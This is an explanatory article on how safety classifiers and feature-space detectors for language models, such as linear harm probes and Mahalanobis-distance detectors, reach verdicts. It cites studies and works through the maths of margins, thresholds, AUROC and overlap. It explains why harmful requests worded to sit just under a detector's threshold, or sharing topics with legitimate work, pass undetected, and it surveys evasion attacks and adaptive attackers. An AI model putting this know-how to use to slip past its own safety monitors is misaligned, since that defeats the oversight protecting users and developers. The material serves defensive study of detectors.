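# Why adversarial inputs near a safety classifier's decision boundary evade feature-space detectors

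## How a safety classifier and a feature-space detector reach a verdict

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a request to an AI system, or the system's reply, as harmful or harmless. Companies that run large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, use such classifiers alongside the main model to stop it from helping with, say, a cyberattack. People who want that help have a reason to word their request so that the classifier mislabels it. An input deliberately designed to be mislabeled is called an adversarial input. The study of such inputs is part of adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this field as concerned with attacks on the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems.

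Some adversarial inputs fall just on the harmless side of the classifier's decision boundary. A second detector, which inspects the model's internal numbers instead of the words, often misses them, partly because of the arithmetic that produces a verdict.

### From a request to a score

When a user types a question about malicious software, the system splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the language model passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers, and a fifty-token question produces fifty lists at every layer.

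A classifier usually takes one list of activations per request, so developers must choose a layer and a way of pooling the tokens. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged the activations of the last eight tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also tried scoring every token and keeping the highest score, because averaging dilutes the signal from a harmful passage in a long text. Averaging produces a single feature vector z, which is a point in feature space, the space of internal numbers a model uses to represent an input.

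The simplest way to judge z is a linear harm probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests. Its score is

s(z) = w·z + b

where w is a list of weights as long as z, w·z is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. Training on labelled examples sets w and b so that harmful requests tend to score high. The direction in which w points is the harm direction, because the score rises along it. An alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold, which developers usually tune on held-out data but which is zero by default. In the Google DeepMind design, a score above the threshold can trigger a safeguard in place of the normal reply.

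With the threshold at zero, the decision boundary is the surface where s(z) = 0, and the classifier's verdict changes there. The margin is the distance from z to that surface:

margin = |s(z)| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The formula holds because a step of length one along w changes the score by exactly ‖w‖, so it takes |s(z)|/‖w‖ such steps to bring the score to zero. A step at right angles to w, however long, leaves the score where it was.

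An example with two features illustrates this. Let w = (3, 4) and b = −10. Then ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, and the boundary is the line 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 10. The table gives the positions of four requests in this plane, the verdict a written safety policy would give for each, and the probe's verdict at a threshold of zero.

| Request | Features z | By the policy | Score s(z) | Margin | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
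| A | (4, 3) | harmful | 14 | 2.8 | harmful |
| B | (0, 0) | harmless | −10 | 2 | harmless |
| C | (2, 0.9) | harmful | −0.4 | 0.08 | harmless |
| D | (1.9, 1) | harmless | −0.3 | 0.06 | harmless |

A lies well inside the harmful side and B well inside the harmless side. C is also on the harmless side, but only 0.08 from the boundary. If the probe is a logistic regression, the usual choice, its score converts into an estimated probability of harm, and a score of zero corresponds to one half. The probability is above 99.999% for A, below 0.01% for B, and about 40% for C. Although C's probability is much closer to one half than B's, the probe outputs the same "harmless" verdict for both. Moving C by (4, −3), at right angles to w, would carry it five units away to (6, −2.1) and leave its score at −0.4.

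### The learned boundary and the line the policy intends

Training produced the line in the example. The developer's policy defines a different boundary in words, and nobody has an equation for that boundary in feature space. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes using more targeted training data to teach a classifier the "intended decision boundary", which implies that the learned boundary differs from the intended one. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) adds that the borders between policy categories can be fuzzy and need not match how a model arranges inputs in feature space.

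Request C is harmful under the policy but falls on the harmless side of the learned boundary. Its small margin measures only how close it is to that boundary, not how harmful the request is. The person who wrote C may want exactly the same thing as the person who wrote A.

D is a borderline request, meaning a legitimate one that resembles a harmful one in topic or wording. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because harmful prompts in that area closely resemble the everyday questions of people who defend computer systems. In the example, D is harmless but scores 0.14 higher than C, which is harmful.

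The same crowding affects real probes. Tsatsos trained probes on four open models with the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test suite that pairs innocent questions containing alarming words with harmful counterparts. He then ran them on 2,474 prompts from other sources. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sound harmful but are benign. He concludes that the probes respond in part to the appearance of harm. The labels came from the benchmark's own moderation, so a few of the "benign" prompts may be arguable, but it is unlikely that a third of them are.

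### Measuring a detector

The detection rate (true-positive rate) is the share of harmful inputs that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate (false-positive rate) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. In the table, a threshold of zero gives a detection rate of one half, because the detector flags A but not C, and a false-alarm rate of zero. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 makes the detector flag C and D too, which raises the detection rate to one and the false-alarm rate to one half.

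AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The harmful request scores higher in three of the table's four harmful–harmless pairs, all except C and D, so the AUROC is 0.75. When the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, Tsatsos shows that AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the gap between the two averages in units of that spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. His probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest. By this formula, the top figure corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1.

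Because AUROC averages over every pair of harmful and harmless requests, a handful of inputs barely changes it. If ten out of a thousand harmful requests dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom, AUROC would fall by only 0.01. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC on an ordinary benchmark even if the few people who try to evade it reliably succeed.

### Two families of feature-space detector

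A feature-space detector judges an input by its features. The harm probe is one such detector, and a developer can use it as the safety classifier itself or as a check on another classifier. Both uses rely on the assumption that future harmful requests will resemble past requests labelled harmful in the respect that w measures.

Distance-based detectors flag inputs whose features lie far from those of ordinary inputs, on the assumption that harmful requests look unusual. One advantage is that nobody needs to collect examples of harm in advance. Qiu and Li describe a recent method of this kind that models only acceptable prompts and treats outliers as suspect.

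In the two-feature example, suppose that ordinary requests cluster around (0, 0) and the detector raises an alarm beyond a distance of 3. Request A, at distance 5, triggers the alarm, but request C, at distance 2.2, does not. A request at (−4, −3) would also trigger it, even though its probe score of −34 is farther on the harmless side than that of any request in the table. Detectors used in practice measure distance more carefully, often using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely ordinary inputs spread in each direction.

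Some designs, such as Qiu and Li's detector, fall between the families. It stores sets of typical harmful and harmless points, finds the nearest of each to a new input, and turns the two distances into a score. On four benchmarks, its AUROC stayed within 0.017 of that of a linear classifier using the same features. Those features came from a separate text encoder that Qiu and Li had tuned to separate harmful from harmless inputs. After such tuning, the choice between using a direction and comparing distances seems to matter little on data of the same kind.

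### The case for harm probes

The main argument for probes is that they add little computation. A language model has to compute its activations anyway to answer, so a probe adds only the weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes outperformed some language-model classifiers with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Google has since put such probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

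Because a probe takes so little compute, it can check every exchange and pass the hard cases to a larger model. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier that uses more compute, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation of the safeguard.

Probes are also accurate on standard tests. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 12.6 million parameters, under 0.2% of the model's own size. They reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. (F1 balances the share of harmful inputs caught against the share of alarms that are correct.)

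Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* that one direction in one layer is enough to separate safe from unsafe prompts. For each domain, they took 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts and computed, at every layer, the direction that best separates the two groups relative to the scatter within each. They chose the layer whose direction gave the highest AUROC on 100 further prompts and trained a linear probe there. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average F1 was 0.99 for finance and 0.98 for law, but around 0.8 for social media and 0.74 for ToxiGen, a collection of disguised hate speech.

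Dedicated guard models, which are language models trained to moderate content, did worse than the probes throughout. The best of them reached 0.88 on finance and 0.67 on ToxiGen. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because each probe was trained on 500 examples from the dataset it was tested on, while the guard models were tested as released.

Ermellino and colleagues also make a causal argument that the harm direction plays an active part in how the model represents safety. They shifted the activations of correctly flagged prompts against this direction and ran the same probe again. Nearly all verdicts flipped to "safe" after a shift of less than 4, while shifts in random directions changed almost nothing. However, a shift of length α against w lowers the score by α‖w‖ whatever the model does with that direction, so every flagged prompt flips as soon as α exceeds its margin, just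 as request A would at 2.8. The experiment therefore measures how wide the margins were. Testing whether the model relies on the direction would require examining what the model does after the shift.

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) describes separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons, each with its own direction. These directions shared a small number of dimensions, one of which was dominant. A single harm direction therefore seems to be a good first approximation, but a poorer one for kinds of harm that depend on hints and context.

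### Origins, and the adaptive attacker

The problem predates chatbots, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get spam past linear filters and leave the message readable. Two groups then arrived at the modern form independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013, posted online in 2017), tested the security of classifiers for handwritten digits and malicious PDF files. They distinguished the label a classifier assigns from the true label, and remarked that an input that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop by slightly changing the threshold. The move to −0.5 in the example is such a change, and it causes the false alarm on D.

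In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wanted to know what image-recognition networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's classification. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected visible changes to the object or its background. The changes they found were almost invisible, and many of the altered pictures also caused errors in other networks, including some trained on different images. The researchers named the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

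In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the weakness mainly to the networks' linear behaviour, rather than to nonlinearity and overfitting, as others had earlier. When a score is the sum of thousands of terms, a tiny change in each term can add up to a large change in the score.

Much of the early defensive work tried to make classifiers label adversarial inputs correctly. Other work tried only to detect these inputs, without recovering their correct labels. *When Not to Classify* (2017) treats the task as anomaly detection, and Biggio and Roli review a defence that rejects inputs whose features lie too far from any training example. Today's feature-space detectors grew out of this work on detection.

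The result of testing such a detector depends on whether the attacker is adaptive, meaning that they take the detector into account. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 case of a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Its designers attacked it with the most aggressive strategy they could think of, and only 0.025% of the malicious files they tried evaded it. They concluded that the detector was surprisingly robust. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and researchers evaded detectors of the same type when they designed an attack specifically for them.

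Ermellino and colleagues tested their harm probes on fixed, single-turn prompts and caution that real users may reword a request repeatedly. *Safety Beyond the Interface* leaves robustness against attackers to future work. Kramár and colleagues did test probes against adaptive attacks, and report that their improvements to the probes did not significantly lower the attacks' success rate.

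## Why the alarm threshold lets some harmful requests through

In the four-request example, catching the harmful request C meant raising a false alarm on D. A company with millions of users faces the same trade-off. If nearly all of its traffic is harmless, even a low false-alarm rate interrupts many people, so the company has to set the threshold high. Harmful requests that score below the threshold then pass, whether or not anyone worded them to evade the detector.

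### Two overlapping curves

Suppose that the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of harmful requests follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but an average of Δ. Δ is the same quantity as d′ in Tsatsos's formula for AUROC.

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33, because 1% of the harmless curve lies to the right of that point. The detection rate is the share of the harmful curve to the right of the same point:

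detection rate = Φ(Δ − 2.33)

With Δ = 2, the AUROC is 0.92, but the threshold lies above the average harmful score, so the detector catches only 37% of harmful requests. With Δ = 3, the AUROC is 0.983 and the detection rate is 75%. The table also includes results for a wider gap and two other false-alarm rates.

| Gap Δ | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection at 1% | Detection at 0.1% |
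|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

AUROC is a poor guide to these detection rates. Widening the gap from 3 to 4 adds only 0.015 to the AUROC but raises detection from 46% to 82% at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Tsatsos's best probe on XSTest had a gap of about 2.1. If its scores followed these curves, it would catch about 41% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate.

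With Δ = 3, the two curves cross at 1.5, halfway between their averages. Any score above 1.5 is more common among harmful requests than among harmless ones. The threshold is 2.33, however, so the detector misses the 18% of harmful requests that score between 1.5 and 2.33, as well as the 7% that score below 1.5. Most of the 25% it misses therefore have scores that are evidence of harm. An attacker can evade the detector with a score just under 2.33, even though about 99% of harmless requests score lower.

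### The cost of a lower threshold

How far a developer can lower the threshold depends on how rare harmful requests are. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful and 999,900 harmless ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector with Δ = 3 flags 75 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so about 1 flag in 134 is correct. Even if a detector caught all 100 harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate, only about 1 flag in 101 would be correct.

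A score of exactly 2.33 is about 12 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so about 840 harmless requests get that score for every harmful one. Lowering the threshold slightly from 2.33 would therefore add about 840 false alarms for each additional harmful request caught.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 1 flag in 23 is correct, and the detection rate falls from 75% to 46%.

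The 1 in 10,000 rate is only an illustration, but at least one company operates at very low false-alarm rates. Anthropic's combined system flagged only 0.05% of queries, so its false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. At that rate, a single detector with Δ = 3 would catch 39% of harmful requests. The two-stage design helps because the first-stage probe can have a much higher false-alarm rate. At a rate of 5.5%, roughly the share of exchanges that the probe passed to the second stage, the detector with Δ = 3 would catch 92% of harmful requests.

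### Measured detection rates

Real scores need not follow normal curves. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) measured detection at a 1% false-alarm rate on 12 small open models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters each. Each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3) supplied a base model, a version tuned to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse.

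For each model, he recorded the activations of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of direct harmful instructions, and 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. He pooled the activations across tokens by keeping the highest value in each dimension. He then computed a harm direction in two ways. The simple method takes the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless activations. The optimised method starts from that direction and adjusts it to maximise a smooth version of AUROC. He used a further 50 requests of each kind to choose the layer.

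The test set contained 670 harmful requests, from AdvBench and two collections that the probes had not been trained on (HarmBench and JailbreakBench), and 750 harmless ones, including 250 from XSTest. Llorente-Saguer first removed the final punctuation from every request. All the AdvBench requests ended in a full stop and almost none of the Alpaca ones did, so a classifier that used only the last character would have had an AUROC above 0.99.

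Averaged over the 12 models, the optimised probe reached an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. Four existing safety classifiers were also run on the same requests. The third column of the table below shows the detection rate that the two-curve model gives for each AUROC.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection by the two-curve model | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|---|
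| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 96% | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 89% | 93.2% |
| Optimised probe | 0.982 | 74% | 79.7% |
| Simple probe | 0.975 | 67% | 70.6% |
| Latent Guard (another probe) | 0.959 | 55% | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.939 | 44% | 30.4% |

The model comes within six percentage points for every detector except ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google that does much worse than its AUROC would suggest. The mixture of harmless requests explains why. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests, depending on their source, when the harmless requests were only ordinary instructions from Alpaca, but 15% to 31% when they were borderline requests from XSTest. A false-alarm rate of 1% on 750 harmless requests allows only seven or eight false alarms. If the borderline requests have the highest scores among the harmless ones, they alone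 determine the threshold.

The measured rates are uncertain because the threshold depends on only a few requests. For the abliterated Qwen2.5 model, the optimised probe's detection rate was 72%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 84%.

The width of the overlap also depends on where the harmful requests come from. With Alpaca as the harmless set, the optimised probe caught 87% of the AdvBench requests, which resembled its training data, but only 65% of those from JailbreakBench and 60% of those from HarmBench. Changing the underlying model can reduce detection even more. When Llorente-Saguer applied the simple harm direction from the base Gemma-3 model to the instruction-tuned version, the AUROC was 0.922 and detection was 18%, compared with 0.979 and 75% for the instruction-tuned version's own direction.

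At this false-alarm rate, a detector can catch almost all plainly worded harmful requests, as WildGuard did. But WildGuard requires running a separate language model, which took about 50 milliseconds per request, while the probe adds about 4 milliseconds to a model that is already running. All the requests were single, cleanly formatted English prompts. Llorente-Saguer did not test adversarial inputs, which he considers the most likely weak point of his probes.

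### A limit on every detector

A more general limit holds whatever shape the two groups of features have:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

Here TV is the total variation distance between the feature distributions of harmful and harmless requests. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the limit to software that tries to identify AI-written essays, but the mathematics is the same for any two groups.

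A detector raises an alarm when an input's features fall in some region A of feature space. Its detection rate, P(A), is the share of harmful requests in that region, and its false-alarm rate, Q(A), is the share of harmless requests there. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) across all possible regions. The detector's region therefore satisfies P(A) − Q(A) ≤ TV, so its detection rate is at most Q(A) + TV.

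For an example, divide feature space into four regions.

| Region | Share of harmless requests | Share of harmful requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% | −65 points |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| 3 | 8% | 30% | +22 points |
| 4 | 2% | 50% | +48 points |

To maximize the difference between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, a detector should flag only the regions that contain a larger share of harmful requests than of harmless ones. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026), a paper on tracing where pictures come from, proves that this rule always attains the total variation distance (TV) and that flagging some inputs at random cannot improve on it. In the example, the rule flags regions 3 and 4, which gives a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so TV is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

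At a lower false-alarm rate, a detector may fall well short of the limit. Flagging only region 4 gives 50% detection at a 2% false-alarm rate, where the limit is 72%. Two normal curves with Δ = 3 have a TV of 0.866, so the limit at a 1% false-alarm rate is 87.6%, but the detector achieves 75%.

The limit still rules out ambitious targets. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) considers a detector meant to catch more than 90% of one group while flagging less than 1% of the other. This requires a total variation distance (TV) above 0.89 between the groups, so an 11% overlap makes the target unreachable. The paper also derives an upper bound on AUROC of ½ + TV − TV²/2. With a TV of 0.2, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.68.

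#### Features and the text behind them

A model's internal features cannot separate the groups better than the text does, as measured by total variation distance. This follows from the data processing inequality, which says that applying any function to two distributions can shrink the total variation distance between them but never increase it. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026), a paper on numerical computation, reviews this theorem. Every region of feature space corresponds to the set of texts whose features land in it, so the groups' probabilities differ by the same amount on the region as on that set of texts.

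Features can make a distinction easier to find, since a weighted sum of activations may capture a difference that no simple rule about words would. But two requests with the same text have the same features, so a detector that uses only those features cannot tell them apart. A developer has to give the detector information from outside the request to distinguish them.

Further requests from the same person are one source of such information. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) analyses a detector that judges several samples together. If samples from one group fall in a certain region more often than samples from the other by a small margin δ, the expected difference in counts after n samples is δn, while random variation grows only with the square root of n. According to Garland, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² samples. The argument assumes that all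 the samples come independently from the same group, so it is little help against someone who hides one harmful request among a hundred innocent ones.

#### Groups whose work resembles harm

The limit also applies to each group of users separately. A group's false-alarm rate is at least the detection rate minus the total variation distance between that group's requests and the harmful ones. Suppose security professionals send 1% of the harmless requests, and the distance between their requests and the harmful ones is 0.3. A detector that catches 80% of harmful requests must then flag at least half of the professionals' requests. Flagging half of them adds only half a percentage point to the overall false-alarm rate, so a detector with an overall rate of 1% could still make the system nearly useless to them.

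If the developer promises every group a low false-alarm rate, the detector misses more of what it should catch. In Garland's illustration, a university wants a false-alarm rate below 1% for every student, and the student whose writing is closest to AI output has a total variation distance of 0.05 from it. The software can then catch at most 6% of AI-written essays.

These values are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. If a classifier labels a fraction a of cases correctly when the two groups are the same size, the total variation distance (TV) between the groups is at least 2a − 1. Poor accuracy doesn't show that TV is small, because a better classifier might exist.

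### Shared topics and missing authorization

Harmful and legitimate requests overlap partly because they concern the same subjects. A harm probe has access only to a request's text, but *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) describes the correct label as depending jointly on the text, the sender's intent and the context, which includes the sender's role, the target and whether the sender is authorized.

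In the extreme case, a harmful request and a harmless one have identical text. An employee investigating an infected server and the intruder who infected it could both ask how a certain program survives a restart. The policy might permit answering only the employee, but the two requests have the same features. Adding "I am authorized" to the request doesn't distinguish the employee, because the intruder can write it too.

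More often the two texts differ, but mainly in the action the sender asks for. Much of the wording can come from the shared subject, so a probe that has learned to recognise dangerous subjects will give both requests high scores.

### An experiment with matched pairs

Schwarz tested whether probes can tell such requests apart. He assembled 450 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form. The harmful request asked for an action that would materially help someone cause harm, while the harmless one asked for analysis, moderation, research or authorized defence. Language models drafted the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair. He divided the pairs into four separate sets and used one of them, Twin-70, which contains 70 pairs, as the main test.

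Schwarz used Llorente-Saguer's simple method to fit one probe for each of five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, training on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests. He set each threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores for 100 other harmful AdvBench requests, aiming to catch about 95% of harmful requests, and then left the probe and the threshold unchanged.

On a broad test of 320 AdvBench requests and 250 harmless XSTest requests, the probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 and flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless requests. On Twin-70, their AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860.

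| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, Twin-70 | Harmful requests flagged, of 70 | Harmless requests flagged, of 70 | Error after refitting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 | 23% |

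The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but only by blocking 69% to 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. A developer who had measured the false-alarm rate only on XSTest would have expected about 1%. Many harmless XSTest prompts share only alarming words with harmful requests, whereas the harmless prompts in Twin-70 share the dangerous subject.

#### The error that remains after refitting

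A badly placed threshold explains only part of the failure. Schwarz kept the same probes, chose new thresholds using some of the Twin-70 pairs, and tested them on the rest. The average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and harmless requests blocked) was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing, as the last column of the table shows.

The probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, but the topic shifts both scores in a pair. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its partner 8, while a harmful request about locks scores 6 and its partner 5. No single threshold works for both pairs. A threshold of 5.5 catches both harmful requests but also blocks the harmless malware request. Raising it to 8.5 fixes that but lets the harmful lock request through.

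Other classifiers trained on the same 200 requests mostly blocked fewer harmless requests but missed more harmful ones. Schwarz tried logistic regression, a support-vector machine and a small neural network on each model's features. With thresholds set by the same rule, they blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests in Twin-70 but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Results were similar on the other three sets of pairs, where the original probes caught 84% to 100% of harmful requests and blocked 47% to 100% of harmless ones. Classifiers that used only the wording, without any activations, also lost most of their accuracy between the broad test and Twin-70.

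#### How much of the overlap is in the features

Much of the overlap in Schwarz's results arose from the direction that the probes had learned on broad data, so the results do not show that the total variation (TV) limit made the task impossible. A probe's score is a function of the features, so it can discard differences that the features contain. When Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs from Twin-70, they reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, with average errors of 4% to 11%. By Garland's formula, an error of 11% corresponds to a TV of at least about 0.77, allowing for the small sample.

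Broader reference data also helped. On three of the models, Schwarz fitted detectors to about 3,000 reviewed requests in 43 categories and accounted for how the activations vary within each class. With thresholds set on separate reference requests, these detectors caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in Twin-70 and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets, they caught 56% to 91% of the harmful requests and blocked 5% to 14% of the harmless ones. These results are a large improvement on the original probes, though a false-alarm rate of 13% would still be too high for many professionals.

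Language models wrote the test pairs, one person labelled them, and they are not a sample of real traffic. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the individual labels but found that the two requests had the same form in only 72% of the pairs. Excluding pairs with disputed labels changed the AUROC by at most about 0.02. In every pair, the relevant difference appears somewhere in the text, so the pairs do not test the harder cases in which only the sender's authorization differs.

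#### Cover near the boundary

These requests weren't adversarial, since nobody reworded them to lower their scores. At the original thresholds, the probes caught nearly all of the harmful ones. The experiment measures how many legitimate requests near the boundary have scores similar to those of harmful ones.

Harmful requests that resemble legitimate ones are more likely to get through when a developer raises the threshold to stop blocking legitimate users. Twin-70's seventy harmless partners are too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate directly, but the two-curve model can estimate how many harmful requests the original probes would catch at that rate. Their AUROCs on Twin-70 correspond to gaps of about 0.75 to 1.5 standard deviations between the curves, so they would catch only about 6% to 21% of the harmful requests. An attacker asking about a subject that many professionals ask about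 would often pass such a detector without any special wording.

### Borderline prompts inside the model

The overlap also occurs outside harm probes. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) studied a signal that needs no trained classifier. At each token of a prompt, they converted a middle layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token. They computed the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when many continuations seem about equally likely. Their main feature, monotonicity, is the share of steps at which the entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is down for their Llama and Qwen models and up for Gemma.

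With everyday conversations and other benign prompts as the harmless set, monotonicity separated the groups with an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama, 0.941 on Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma. The researchers then replaced the harmless set with JailbreakBench's benign prompts, which are close in style to harmful requests. These include a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and a request for a fictional biography of someone who commits identity theft. The average AUROC fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma.

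Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the two groups inside the model. They show that, for Llama, the entropy features have similar distributions for the benign JailbreakBench prompts and the AdvBench prompts. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built more than whether it is harmful.

Overlap alone would lower the AUROC only to about 0.5, but several results are far below that. On Llama, monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.09 against the harmful prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark. It separated the two groups clearly but in the wrong direction, with a benign prompt scoring higher than a harmful one about nine times in ten. Differences in length or vocabulary might be responsible, but the researchers leave a comparison with such simple measures to future work. Some labels are also debatable. The benign set includes a request for an email that asks a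 user for login credentials, which could well count as phishing under a strict policy.

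## Why distance-based detectors see nothing unusual

A distance-based detector can in principle catch kinds of harm that nobody has anticipated because, unlike a harm probe, it does not depend on which harmful requests a developer collected. But it can miss a harmful request that is ordinary in almost every respect that the model represents.

### The Mahalanobis detector

To build the standard detector of this kind, a developer collects the feature vectors of many ordinary requests and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The covariance matrix records how widely each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. For a new request with features z, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance

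d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

and raises an alarm if d² exceeds a threshold. The developer sets the threshold so that only a small share of ordinary requests, say 5%, exceed it.

The factor Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation against the usual variation in that direction. Suppose that, in the earlier two-feature example, ordinary requests centre on (0, 0) and their features are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 in z₁ and 1 in z₂. Then d² = z₁²/4 + z₂², and the 5% threshold is 5.99. Request A, at (4, 3), has a d² of 13 and triggers an alarm. The harmful request C, at (2, 0.9), has a d² of 1.81, slightly less than the 1.90 of its harmless neighbour D.

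Correlations between features also affect d². When two features normally rise and fall together, a request with one high and the other low gets a large d², even if each value is common on its own.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied this distance to image-recognition networks. At each layer, the method fits a mean for each class of training image and one covariance matrix for all classes. It then measures an input's distance to the nearest class mean at each layer and combines these distances using learned weights. It assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), classifying images by this distance worked about as well as using the networks' usual output, or better, which supports the assumption.

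The covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate when there are many features. With 1,000 features, Σ has 500,500 distinct entries, far more than a few hundred examples can determine. Developers often use shrinkage, which pulls the estimate toward a simpler matrix, or ignore the correlations between features.

### Neighbours, confidence and energy

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the feature vectors of ordinary inputs and flags a new input if its closest stored vectors are far away. It does not assume that the features follow a normal distribution. Some versions use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

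A softmax-confidence detector uses the classifier's output probabilities. The softmax function produces these by turning the raw score for each class into probabilities that sum to one. The detector treats an input as abnormal when its highest probability is low, because this means the classifier is undecided. With two classes, this happens near the decision boundary.

An energy detector uses the raw scores to compute energy, which is the negative logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Energy is high when no class has a high raw score, and the detector treats high energy as abnormal. For example, raw scores of (8, 2) and (1, −5) both give the first class a probability of 99.8%, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. Their energies are about −8 and −1, so the second input is more abnormal by energy but not by confidence.

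### One direction among a thousand

Suppose a model represents each request by 1,000 features, which across ordinary requests are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then d² is the sum of the 1,000 squared features. Each square averages 1, so d² averages 1,000. Its standard deviation is √2,000, or about 45. A threshold of about 1,075 gives a 5% false-alarm rate.

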